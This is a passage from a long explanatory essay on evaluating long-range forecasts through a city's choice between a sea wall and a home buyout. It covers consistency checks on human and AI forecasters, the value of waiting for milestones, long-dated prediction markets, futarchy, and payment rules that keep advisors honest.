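If someone had assumed that the effect in the first eighteen months would continue, their estimate would have been nearly twice the true effect. The index's estimate was almost right, but only once it had enough early data.

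The success is a little less reassuring than it looks. With six quarters of data, the key assumption passed a statistical test, but the assumption that early results meant the same thing in both datasets failed one. The researchers could run these tests only because the nine years had passed. Someone using the method before the long-run results arrive can't test the key assumption. Without that assumption, if the outcome could take any value, the data are compatible with an effect of any size. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of early measures that have worked for particular kinds of programme.

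Technology companies have tried many more such predictions over shorter periods. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered the experience of 26 specialists, who mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

The exceptions tend to involve changes that please people at first and wear them down later. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else on most measures, but after two years they were less active. Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, in which the early effect is the opposite of the later one.

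The city could make the same mistake with its wall. Fewer flooded streets in the first ten years would look like success, but if the dry streets attracted new building, a tide that topped the wall in 2040 would do more damage than before. The city would therefore have to include the number of homes behind the wall in its early measures. The method estimates the effects of an action, so it could help the city compare the wall with the buyout, but not predict whether the storm tide will come.

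### Forecasts that have to fit together

Some tests need neither an outcome nor a milestone. Probabilities for different periods have to agree with each other, and people often misjudge how quickly small risks add up. If the yearly risk is r and stays constant, the risk over n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts see a 0.3% chance that AI will be involved in a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. These figures are consistent, because a nearly steady risk of 0.07% to 0.09% a year would produce both. An expert who thought the risk was 1% a year could not consistently accept the 2% forecast, because 1% a year compounds to 21% over 24 years.

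The yearly risk need not be constant, but an advisor who expects it to change should be able to explain when and why. Suppose the city's advisor gives the storm tide a 3% chance in each of the next five years. For the cumulative chance to reach 80% by the end of 2041, the yearly risk would have to average about 14% after those five years. Asking what will cause the increase may reveal a mistake or a good milestone.

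A forecast should also be consistent with the advisor's own conditional forecasts. Suppose the advisor sees a 60% chance that the sea will rise unusually fast by 2031, and puts the chance of the storm tide at 85% if it does and 50% if it doesn't. These figures imply a 71% chance of the storm tide (0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50%), not 80%. The city should ask for the figures on separate occasions, because an advisor who gives them all at once can adjust the last one to fit.

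### How much a forecast should move

An advisor who updates a forecast every year leaves a trail that the city can check. If the forecasts are sound, no one should be able to predict whether the next change will be up or down. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a further test from this rule. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster whose beliefs are correct on average, the two must match:

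expected sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − expected value of p_T(1 − p_T)

Here p₀ is the first forecast and p_T the last. For a single change, p₁ equals p₀ on average, so the expected value of (p₁ − p₀)² is the expected value of p₁² minus p₀², which equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Adding up all the changes proves the formula.

For example, at the high-tide milestone the city's estimate has a 30% chance of rising from 20% to 47% and a 70% chance of falling to 9%, so its expected movement is 0.030. The city's uncertainty is expected to fall by the same amount, from 0.160 to 0.130.

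Suppose the advisor reports 80%, 60%, 85%, 55% and 80% in successive years. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.255, but the advisor is no more certain than at the start. This is weak evidence that the advisor reacts to every storm and then forgets it. A sound forecaster who starts at 80% should expect total movement of 0.16 by the time the question settles, and that average alone allows movement of 0.255 or more up to 63% of the time. The city would need many series of forecasts to tell overreaction from an eventful few years.

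Too little movement is even harder to detect. An advisor who repeats an estimate of 80% every year shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass the test until 2041.

### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

These tests suit AI systems well because a system can answer thousands of related questions, each without access to its other answers. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that GPT-4 and an earlier model failed simple checks, such as whether the chances they gave for an event and its opposite added up to 100%.

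Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, then asked whether consistency could be used as a proxy for accuracy. They gave a range of AI forecasters sets of related questions and checked the answers against ten rules. One rule was that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. They measured each failure by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make by trading against the inconsistent forecasts. They also scored the forecasters' accuracy on questions that had settled within a few months, taken from forecasting websites or written from news articles.

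More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores, but how strongly the two were correlated depended on the consistency rule. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted the Brier score perfectly.

| Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
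| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of this link exists because better models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency score was only slightly more informative than this exam, which doesn't test forecasting, although the best single rule did much better.

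When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts passed the targeted checks more often but did not become reliably more accurate. A forecaster can even pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. Consistency is thus more useful as an unannounced test than as a training target, because once a developer trains a system to pass, its consistency may no longer indicate accuracy.

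The models in the study are now old. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, remarks that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%". If nearly all of them pass the easy checks, those checks can no longer separate good forecasters from bad ones. The harder conditional checks may still separate them, since Alexander puts conditional forecasting first among the skills that researchers have yet to establish in AI. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that settle by 2028, but until then nobody can say whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over years.

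Even a perfect result on a consistency test wouldn't answer the city's main question. An advisor who gives the storm tide a 10.2% chance every year and an 80% chance over fifteen years is consistent, and so is an expert who says 1.5% and 20%. Consistency tests can expose an advisor who hasn't thought the forecast through, but they can't show which of two consistent forecasts is more accurate.

### Committing in stages

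The city may not have to choose between them yet. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, keeping the alternatives open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They were writing about developing wild land, but building a sea wall or demolishing a neighbourhood is just as hard to reverse.

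As before, the buyout costs $100 million more than the wall and saves $300 million if the storm tide comes. The city gives the advisor's view a 20% chance of being right, so it puts the chance of the tide at 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%. Buying the homes now would leave the city $4 million worse off on average than building the wall, so if it had to decide today, it would build the wall.

Suppose instead that the city can wait for the high-tide milestone at the end of 2031. For simplicity, assume the storm tide can't come before then and costs stay the same.

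- If the high tides come, the chance of the storm tide rises to 48%. The buyout is then worth $44 million more than the wall, and the city buys the homes.
- If they don't, the chance falls to 25%, and the city builds the wall.

The city estimates a 30% chance of the first case, so waiting is worth 0.3 × $44 million, or $13.2 million. The city should pay up to that amount for temporary barriers and other measures that keep both plans possible.

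Waiting has this value only because the milestone could change the decision. If the city gave the advisor's view a 5% chance, even a run of high tides would raise the chance of the storm tide to only 29%, below the one third at which the buyout breaks even. The city would build the wall either way, so it should start now.

While it waits, the city could sensibly stop issuing permits for new homes in the lowest streets, buy houses there when their owners want to sell, and design the foundations so that the wall can be raised later. It should also write down now what it will do for each possible result in 2031, and set aside the money, because otherwise the same argument will start again when the results arrive.

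Waiting can be expensive, or it can rule out one of the choices. Suppose an ordinary flood that the wall would have stopped has a 10% chance of hitting the streets before 2031 and would cause $150 million of damage. The expected loss from waiting is then $15 million, which is more than the option is worth. Continued building in the low-lying streets would also make the buyout more expensive. If its extra cost rises from $100 million to $150 million by 2031, the buyout would not be worthwhile even after a run of high tides, and a city that waited would in effect have chosen the wall.

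A city with more confidence in its advisor should act at once if waiting would raise the cost to $150 million. If the city gave the advisor's view a 30% chance, buying the homes today would be worth $14 million more than the wall, and waiting would be worth only $6.3 million. If the cost stayed the same, waiting would be worth $23.8 million.

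## Prediction markets on distant outcomes

While the city waits for its milestones, it could look to a prediction market for a running estimate from people with money at stake. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts on a future event. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If one trader pays 60 cents for "yes" and another pays 40 cents for "no", together they supply the dollar that the winner collects.

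A trader who thinks an event is 80% likely expects a profit of 20 cents from buying a 60-cent "yes" contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Buying pushes the price up, and traders who think the event is less likely push it down by buying "no". If the contract settles next month, they soon get their money back, so correcting even a small error is worthwhile. People therefore read a price of 60 cents as a probability of about 60%.

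That reading depends on how much each trader bets. Under one common assumption about their attitude to risk, the price equals traders' average belief, weighted by their money. For example, if traders with a tenth of the money put the probability at 80% and the rest put it at 20%, the price is 26 cents. If traders instead bet everything they have, a 60-cent price could reflect an average belief anywhere from 36% to 84%, according to a result by the economist Charles Manski cited in *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026).

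### What a fifteen-year wait does to the price

Suppose traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest on their stakes. A dollar due in fifteen years is then worth 1/1.04¹⁵ dollars today, or about 56 cents. To a trader who puts the probability of "yes" at 80%, a "yes" contract on the storm tide is worth about 44 cents and a "no" contract about 11 cents. The trader will buy "yes" only below 44 cents, and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 89 cents, so this trader won't correct any price in between.

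Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived a general formula for this no-trade band. Let b be the amount a trader could have by the settlement date from investing $1 elsewhere. At a price of p, a trader stays out if their belief, q, satisfies

1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb

Money invested at 4% grows by a factor of 1.80 over fifteen years. When a contract costs 50 cents, anyone who puts the probability of the outcome between 10% and 90% therefore stays out of the market, including the advisor and the other experts.

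The two sides can't bet against each other. The advisor would pay at most 44.4 cents for "yes", and an expert who puts the probability at 20% would pay at most 44.4 cents for "no", which leaves them 11 cents short of the dollar needed to fund the bet. Two traders who plan to hold their contracts until 2041 will bet only if their probability estimates differ by more than 80 percentage points.

The wait also pulls prices towards the middle. Even traders certain that the tide was coming, or certain that it wasn't, would pay no more than 56 cents for the side they expected to win. New bets between such traders are therefore possible only when "yes" costs between 44 and 56 cents, whatever the real risk. A city that read a price of 50 cents as a 50% risk would buy the homes, because the buyout breaks even at a risk of one third, but the price would be almost useless as a guide to the real risk.

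Shorter waits have a milder effect. If b is 1.1 and "yes" costs 80 cents, a buyer of "yes" must think the probability is at least 88%, but a buyer of "no" need only think it is 78% or less. "Yes" ties up four times as much money, so the wait deters more of its buyers, and the price tends to fall.

### How interest on stakes narrows the band

A market can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. The table shows when a trader who thinks the outcome has an 80% chance of happening would buy, assuming the price stays steady and the market pays interest monthly.

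| Time to settlement | Interest on stake | Return elsewhere | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" when "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 4% | 79.7 cents | 80.1 cents |
| 2 years | None | 4% | 74 cents | 82 cents |
| 15 years | None | 4% | 44 cents | 89 cents |
| 15 years | 3.5% | 4% | 73 cents | 82 cents |
| 15 years | 3.5% | 10% | 26 cents | 93 cents |

Interest of 3.5% makes a fifteen-year contract about as attractive as a two-year contract without interest. The interest makes much less difference to someone who expects to earn 10% a year from shares.

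Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, now pays 3.50% annual interest on cash and open positions to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when it began paying interest in October 2024, according to Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, and Kalshi can change it at any time. Interactive Brokers advertised 3.13% on its forecast contracts in July 2026. It gives the size of the US national debt in 2035 as an example of a question on which traders could earn interest while they wait.

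Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, pays 4.00% interest, but only on selected contracts. In March 2026, the list of eligible contracts covered 13 events, none later than the 2028 US presidential election. A new contract on a city's storm tide would therefore not automatically earn interest.

These markets pay interest on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid for it. Maresca (2026) points out in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that a trader who buys at 50 cents earns half as much interest if the price falls to 25 cents. A contrarian who turns out to be right in 2041 could spend years earning reduced interest.

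Maresca tested the effect of interest in 400 simulated markets, each with ten AI traders. The traders received separate samples of evidence about an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%, and could also invest in a safe asset or a risky one. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away cut the share of the traders' wealth in the market from 75% to 17%. Paying interest at the safe asset's rate raised that share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy caused by the delay.

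The loss was small to begin with, as the longer wait increased the average pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in the theoretical model that Maresca adapted. But each trader's evidence was usually within a point or two of the truth, so the experiment didn't test a market in which one side believes the probability is 80% and the other 20%. Kalshi introduced interest in 2024 and Polymarket in 2025, so no contract opened since then has run for much more than two years, and evidence from real markets on the effect of interest will take time to gather.

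Research may not be worthwhile for traders even if the market fully compensates them for waiting. An early post in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* series considers a market that invests stakes in an index fund growing at 5% a year. A trader who corrects a 5% pricing error earns that 5% once, while a stock-picker who finds shares growing at 6% earns an extra 1% every year. After fifteen years, each dollar would have grown to about $2.18 for the trader and $2.40 for the stock-picker.

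### How accurate long-dated prices have been

Page and Clemen checked their theory against 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. As the theory predicts, the bias towards 50 cents was larger when settlement was more than 100 days away. Intrade already paid interest on balances above $20,000, so either too few traders qualified or the rate was too low to remove the bias.

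More recent data show a similar pattern. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le estimated whether Kalshi prices for each subject and time to settlement were too close to 50 cents or too far from it, and by how much. The table applies those estimates to a price of 80 cents, leaving out any general bias towards "yes" or "no".

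| Subject | Chance implied by 80 cents in the last hour | Chance implied by 80 cents more than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 87% | 92% |
| Sports | 82% | 92% |
| Weather | 72% | 87% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 80% | 87% |
| Finance | 79% | 84% |
| Entertainment | 75% | 79% |

Prices more than a month ahead were too close to 50% in every subject except entertainment. The differences between subjects are less certain, because about half of the variation in Le's estimates may be noise.

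Waiting can't be the only cause of the bias. Bürgi and colleagues studied 313,972 Kalshi prices, all from the last ten days before a market closed, when traders give up little interest by tying up their money. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances.

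In these records, events priced at 20 cents generally happened less than 20% of the time. This bias therefore gives the city no reason to think that a low price understates the chance of the storm tide its contrarian advisor predicts.

None of this evidence covers decades. Page and Clemen's longest market lasted 649 days. Le's longest category is "more than a month", and the Kalshi trades began in July 2021, so none of those contracts can have traded for more than four and a half years before settling. Extending a short-range pattern can also give absurd results. Maresca says that Page and Clemen's fitted curve implies errors of more than 30 percentage points for some contracts with only two years to run.

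Some contracts have very distant dates. The dataset *kalshi scraper* includes one on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099. Its price was about 11 cents in April 2026. Traders held about 40,000 contracts, so the winners would share only about $40,000.

### Markets against forecasting polls

The city could instead ask forecasters for probabilities, average them and score each person later. Researchers call this a prediction poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared markets and polls on the same questions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament whose seasons lasted about nine months. The two methods were statistically tied. The choice of forecasters mattered much more. Under both methods, small groups of forecasters with excellent records beat crowds about three times their size.

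In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, ordinary markets, in which traders must find someone to take the other side, did worse than team-based polls when settlement was months away, but about equally well in the last few weeks. If the gap keeps growing as settlement gets further away, team-based polls would do better on a fifteen-year question, but nobody has tested this.

Adding an automated trader, which always offers a price, may narrow the gap. In an experiment with 147 questions and more than 1,300 forecasters, Atanasov and colleagues found that markets with an automated trader were more accurate than ordinary ones, especially on questions with little activity. If the city covered any losses the automated trader made, its advisor could bet without finding an opponent, but the advisor's own money would still be tied up until 2041.

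Markets have a better record against opinion polls. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared national polls from five US presidential elections with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, according to Maresca, and clearly outperformed the polls more than 100 days before the election. But polls measure how people currently intend to vote and are not forecasts, so this doesn't show that markets beat a panel of forecasters.

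### Thin trading, disputes and platforms that close

Long-dated markets are likely to attract little money, as even short-dated ones often do. After Bürgi and colleagues excluded Kalshi contracts that had attracted less than $1,000, the median contract in their study had attracted $8,982 in total. Low volume does not necessarily make prices inaccurate. Page and Clemen found no link between volume and bias, and *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a study of a site where people bet play money, found that most of the accuracy came from the first 1,000 units of trading. But the same study found that a few days after opening, prices in markets with a year to run were no more informative than the base rate.

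Thin trading also makes a price easier to manipulate. A firm that manages buyouts might spend a few thousand dollars to raise the price of "yes" and make the flood look more likely. If the market resolved soon, other traders would push the price back for an easy profit. In a fifteen-year market that paid no interest on deposits, most of them would have no reason to respond while the price stayed inside their no-trade bands.

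Someone must also decide who has won. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) lists ten platforms, whose methods range from a decision by the operator to a vote among holders of a digital token. If missing data make the outcome impossible to determine, Kalshi can set a "fair payout allocation" between the two sides. Polymarket can also split the payout in some markets.

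The city's tide gauge could fail or move before 2041, and the market might then split the payout, giving each side 50 cents. If traders saw a 20% chance of a split, a "yes" contract would be worth 74 cents instead of 80 to someone who otherwise thought "yes" was 80% likely, and 26 cents instead of 20 to someone who thought it was 20% likely, before any discount for the wait. Uncertainty about settlement therefore also pulls prices towards 50 cents.

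Careless wording can also keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Astral Codex Ten describes a contract on the Foresight Exchange, a market founded in 1996, about whether the US government would collapse by 2025. In 2021 it still traded at 20%, perhaps because one of the listed signs of collapse was a gold price of $2,500 an ounce. Gold passed that price in 2024 without the government collapsing.

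The platform may fail before the contract resolves. The oldest of the ten platforms in the 2026 list opened in 2014, so none has completed a fifteen-year contract, though the Iowa market dates from 1988. In April 2026 Fortune reported that the federal government was suing three states over their attempts to regulate Kalshi and Polymarket more tightly. If traders saw a 3% chance each year that the platform would fail and lose their money, they would give it a 63% chance of surviving fifteen years. If the platform also paid no interest, the trader who puts the probability of "yes" at 80% would pay only 28 cents for it.

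If the flood could bankrupt the city, a market run by the city would understate the risk, because traders would pay less for a "yes" contract that the city might be unable to honour. Advisors would likewise understate the risk if a flood made their own payment less likely.

### Selling before the outcome

A trader doesn't have to wait until 2041 to profit, because another trader may buy the contract before then. Suppose the advisor buys "yes" at 20 cents, and a run of high tides by 2031 persuades others to pay 45 cents. The advisor can sell and more than double the money ten years before settlement. The chance to sell early is the best reply to the objection that markets can't reward a correct contrarian in time.

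Astral Codex Ten points out that resale works only if evidence arrives gradually, so it has the same limit as scoring against a later panel. The next buyer also has to wait. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere and the stake earns no interest, even a buyer in 2031 who was certain of the flood would pay at most 68 cents for a contract that pays $1 ten years later.

Resale can also reward someone who is wrong about the tide. A trader who puts the risk at 5% might buy "yes" at 20 cents before an alarming television documentary and sell at 30 cents a week later. The profit shows skill at predicting other people's opinions, much as it would in a market that settles on a later forecast. The city therefore shouldn't treat an advisor's trading profits as evidence of accurate long-range forecasting unless the advisor held the contracts until they settled.

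### When the advisor disagrees with the price

The city should work out which beliefs would lead someone to trade at a given price before treating that price as evidence against its advisor. A fifteen-year contract priced at 50 cents that pays no interest doesn't contradict an advisor who puts the probability at 80%, because nobody with that belief would buy the contract to hold. If the market pays 3.5% interest and "yes" trades at 25 cents, only people who put the probability between about 18% and 27% have no reason to trade. Anyone who put it at 80% should be buying, so the low price suggests that few people with money to spare accept the advisor's argument.

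That is still weak evidence if the whole market holds $9,000, or if the traders rely on the same flood model as the other experts. The city could learn more by watching whether the price moves after the advisor publishes the evidence. If informed traders read it and the price stays at 25 cents, the city should ask them what they found unconvincing. Even from an accurate price, the city would learn only about the tide. To compare the buyout with the wall, it would need markets conditional on each decision.

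The city could also ask the advisor to bet. At 25 cents with interest, an advisor who really believes the probability is 80% should want to buy. A refusal is therefore a reason for doubt, unless the advisor is short of money, dislikes risk or has a professional duty not to bet. At 50 cents without interest, the city should expect an honest advisor to refuse.

An advisor's willingness to bet may prove very little. Suppose the advisor privately believes the probability is 20% but hopes to earn $500,000 managing the buyout. Buying 10,000 "yes" contracts at 25 cents would cost $2,500, with an expected loss of only about $400 in today's money, so the bet could be worthwhile as advertising. If the bet were certain to win the work, the expected loss would not outweigh the fee until the advisor bought about 12 million contracts for $3 million, which is more than a market this thin could absorb.

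Large bets don't reliably reflect better information either. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the observed frequencies than prices in single-contract trades, but the difference was not reliable on Polymarket.

An advisor who can sell early has another reason to exaggerate. They could buy "yes" at 25 cents, publish a frightening report and sell when the price reaches 35 cents. If the city wants to treat a bet as a sign of sincerity, it should require the advisor to disclose all related positions and place the contracts in escrow until settlement. An AI advisor has no money of its own to lose, so a bet in its name would show only how much its developer was willing to risk.

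## Judging a recommended action when only one path is taken

A bet on the storm tide will settle whether the city builds the wall or buys the homes. A bet on which plan is better is much harder to settle, because the city will carry out only one of them. Suppose the wall costs $200 million and the buyout $300 million, and that a storm tide would do $300 million of damage behind the wall and none after a buyout. The total cost by the end of 2041 would be:

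| | Storm tide comes | No storm tide |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | $500 million | $200 million |
| Buyout | $300 million | $300 million |

If the city buys the homes, it will observe only a figure from the bottom row. The engineers may have misjudged how much damage a flood would do behind the wall, but nothing that happens will show the error. The city's choice depended on forecasts for both plans, and the outcome can test only the forecast for the plan it chose.

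### Why conditional forecasts do not show cause and effect

The city could ask for conditional forecasts of flood damage if it buys the homes and if it builds the wall, and compare the two. Karger and colleagues warn against treating such a difference as the effect of the action. In their example, governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying of Covid. An honest forecaster may therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while being sure that mandates save lives.

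An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and a mandate cuts deaths by 10% either way.

| Epidemic | Chance of a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 450,000 | 500,000 |
| Mild | 20% | 90,000 | 100,000 |

If there is a mandate, the epidemic is 80% likely to be severe, so the forecast is 0.8 × 450,000 + 0.2 × 90,000, or 378,000 deaths. If there is no mandate, the forecast is 0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000, or 180,000. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes a policy that saves lives look as if it doubles the number of deaths. Forecasts for the city could mislead in the same way, because the council is more likely to buy the homes if the sea has been rising alarmingly.

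When Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring to rank Covid policies, they had forecasters assume that each policy would start immediately, with everything else unchanged. The wording has to specify "immediately" because a mandate that starts in a year could begin in many different circumstances. A simple forecast of how many people will die includes the chance that the government adopts the policy later, so the comparison needs a separate forecast that assumes the government doesn't act now.

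### The dispute over markets that choose policies

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that markets could guide decisions. In futarchy, the form of government he later built on this idea, voters choose the goals, and traders buy contracts on how well each policy would meet them. The government adopts the policy whose contracts have the best price. The exchange cancels all bets on the rejected policies and returns the traders' money.

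In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices measure the wrong thing. The price of a contract that the exchange may cancel reflects what traders expect to see if the government adopts the policy, which can differ from what the policy would cause. An earlier post, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares the problem to the one in observational studies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes a similar argument about a US presidential election held under a threat from North Korea. If voters turn to the tougher candidate when an attack looks likely, market prices could imply a higher chance of war if that candidate wins, even if electing them would make war less likely.

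A government that always followed the market would have no private reasons for its choice, which removes part of the problem. But traders may still expect other traders to know something. Suppose contracts pay $1 if the chosen plan prevents serious damage. A trader gives the buyout a 60% chance of success. The wall is certain to work if the ground beneath it is sound and certain to fail if it isn't, and the trader thinks the ground is 55% likely to be sound. The trader also thinks there is an 80% chance that others already know whether it is.

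If others know that the ground is bad, they will push down the price of the wall contract, the city will choose the buyout, and the trader will get a refund. So the trader loses money on the wall contract only if the ground is bad and nobody knows it. The city builds the wall in 64% of all cases (0.8 × 55% + 20%), and the wall works in 55% of all cases. A wall contract is therefore worth 0.55 ÷ 0.64, or 86 cents, compared with 60 cents for the buyout. If everyone reasons this way and nobody knows whether the ground is bad, the city will build the wall, even though the buyout was more likely to succeed.

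One answer in Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, is to use prices that apply only if the government decides at random, since a random decision can't depend on what anyone knows. Other defenders argue that the prices don't have to measure each policy's effect accurately, as long as the best policy has the best price. That is true, but in the example above the worse plan has the better price. The distortion would disappear if everyone learned the condition of the ground before trading closed, so the size of the flaw depends on how much relevant information remains private.

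Randomising the decision requires traders to put up more money. Suppose the city agrees to a 10% chance of deciding by coin toss, and all bets are refunded if it decides any other way. Traders would get their money back 90% of the time, so they would need to bet ten times as much to earn the same expected reward for their research. A government with many decisions could let traders use the same money to back bets on all of them, but this city is deciding only whether to build one sea wall.

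The city would also have a 5% chance of carrying out the plan that looked worse. If the tide really is 80% likely, the buyout costs $140 million less than the wall on average, so that chance adds $7 million to the city's expected cost. The council would have to go through with the worse-looking plan if it were selected. If traders doubted that it would, the prices would again depend on what they thought might change the council's mind.

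*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the good record of ordinary prediction markets doesn't carry over to markets used to make decisions, because ordinary markets don't affect the events they forecast. This is a fair reason not to rely on that record, but it doesn't show that a carefully randomised market would fail.

### How an advisor can gain by misdescribing an option

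A single advisor can exploit the same gap. Suppose the city asks for the chance of serious flood damage under each plan and always chooses the plan with the lower figure. It pays the advisor $100,000 × (1 − Brier score) for the forecast about that plan. The advisor believes the chance is 80% with the wall and 40% after a buyout, since roads and pumping stations would remain.

| Report for wall | Report for buyout | City's choice | Advisor's expected payment |
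|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% (honest) | Buyout | $76,000 |
| 80% | 90% (false) | Wall | $84,000 |

The advisor earns more by persuading the city to choose the worse plan, because an outcome with an 80% chance is easier to predict well than one with a 40% chance. The advisor is not penalized for the false claim about the buyout, since the city will never test it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The best available plan could lead to any of several outcomes, while another plan is certain to end badly. An expert paid by the Brier score earns more by recommending the plan that is certain to end badly.

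*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can profit from lying in a market that pays experts for improving on the current forecast. The market's forecast gives solar power a two-thirds chance of being profitable for a company and wind power a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert says so, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, and the expert can then collect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

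In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if a principal always takes the option that looks best in one expert's forecasts, no payment rule can make honesty about every option strictly the best strategy. Two experts who disagree only about a rejected option earn the same from the same report, so the payment can't give both a strict incentive to report their true beliefs.

### Giving every option a chance of being chosen

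Chen and colleagues restore honesty by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing the payment by that chance. Suppose the city will choose the buyout with probability r and the wall with probability 1 − r. The expected payment is

r × (buyout score ÷ r) + (1 − r) × (wall score ÷ (1 − r)) = buyout score + wall score

The probabilities cancel out, so the advisor can't gain by steering the city towards either plan. In the example above, honest forecasts would earn an average of $160,000 ($76,000 + $84,000). Reporting 90% for the buyout instead of 40% would now cost the advisor $25,000.

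Chen and colleagues compare the city to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on those. They will prepare equally for all of them only if every question might be marked and the less likely ones are worth more when they are.

The city can set the preferred plan's chance as close to 100% as it likes, but the payment for a good forecast about the other plan grows as that plan's chance shrinks. If the wall has a 5% chance of being built, the city might owe the advisor $2 million for a good forecast, and if it has a 1% chance, $10 million. The city must also build the wall if the draw selects it. Most councils would find it hard to explain why they knowingly carried out the worse of two plans to get an honest forecast.

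### Giving the advisor a share of the result

A principal who always follows the recommendation can still reward the expert for a good one. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payment rules give an expert no reason to recommend a worse plan or misreport what to expect from the recommended one. Under all of these rules, the principal in effect gives or sells the expert shares in the project.

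Suppose the city measures its result as $500 million minus the total cost by 2041. The buyout's result is $200 million with or without a storm tide, while the wall's is $300 million without one and zero with one. An advisor who is paid 0.1% of the result and thinks the tide is 80% likely expects $200,000 from the buyout and $60,000 from the wall. An advisor with the same share who thinks it is 20% likely still expects $200,000 from the buyout, but $240,000 from the wall. Each expects to earn more by recommending the plan they believe is better for the city.

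To learn how good the advisor thinks the plan is, the city can sell shares at a rising price. Let y be the result in hundreds of millions of dollars, v the result the advisor predicts, and K a fixed sum. The city pays

K × (vy − v²/2)

This is like buying v shares, each worth y, when each share costs more than the last. If the advisor expects an average result of m, the expected payment is K(vm − v²/2), which reaches its maximum of Km²/2 when v = m. The advisor therefore does best to report m honestly and, as long as the results aren't negative, to recommend the plan with the highest m. If K is $50,000, the advisor who thinks the tide is 80% likely expects $100,000 from recommending the buyout and $9,000 from recommending the wall.

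Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the principal can't get much more than this. Apart from extreme cases, if two forecasts for the recommended plan imply the same average result, a rule that never rewards bad recommendations must pay the same average amount for both. The principal can therefore strictly reward the expert for reporting the plan's average value, but not for reporting the probability of a particular outcome.

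In the city's case, an advisor who thinks the tide is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 50% likely would both recommend the buyout and predict a result of $200 million, so the city would not learn which one it had hired. However, it can score the storm-tide forecast separately, because the tide gauge will show whether the tide occurred whichever plan the city chooses.

If there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, since an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a plan that will fail. Shares also don't remove the fifteen-year wait, and they reward luck as well as judgement. If the city followed a sound recommendation to build the wall and the tide came anyway, the advisor would get nothing.

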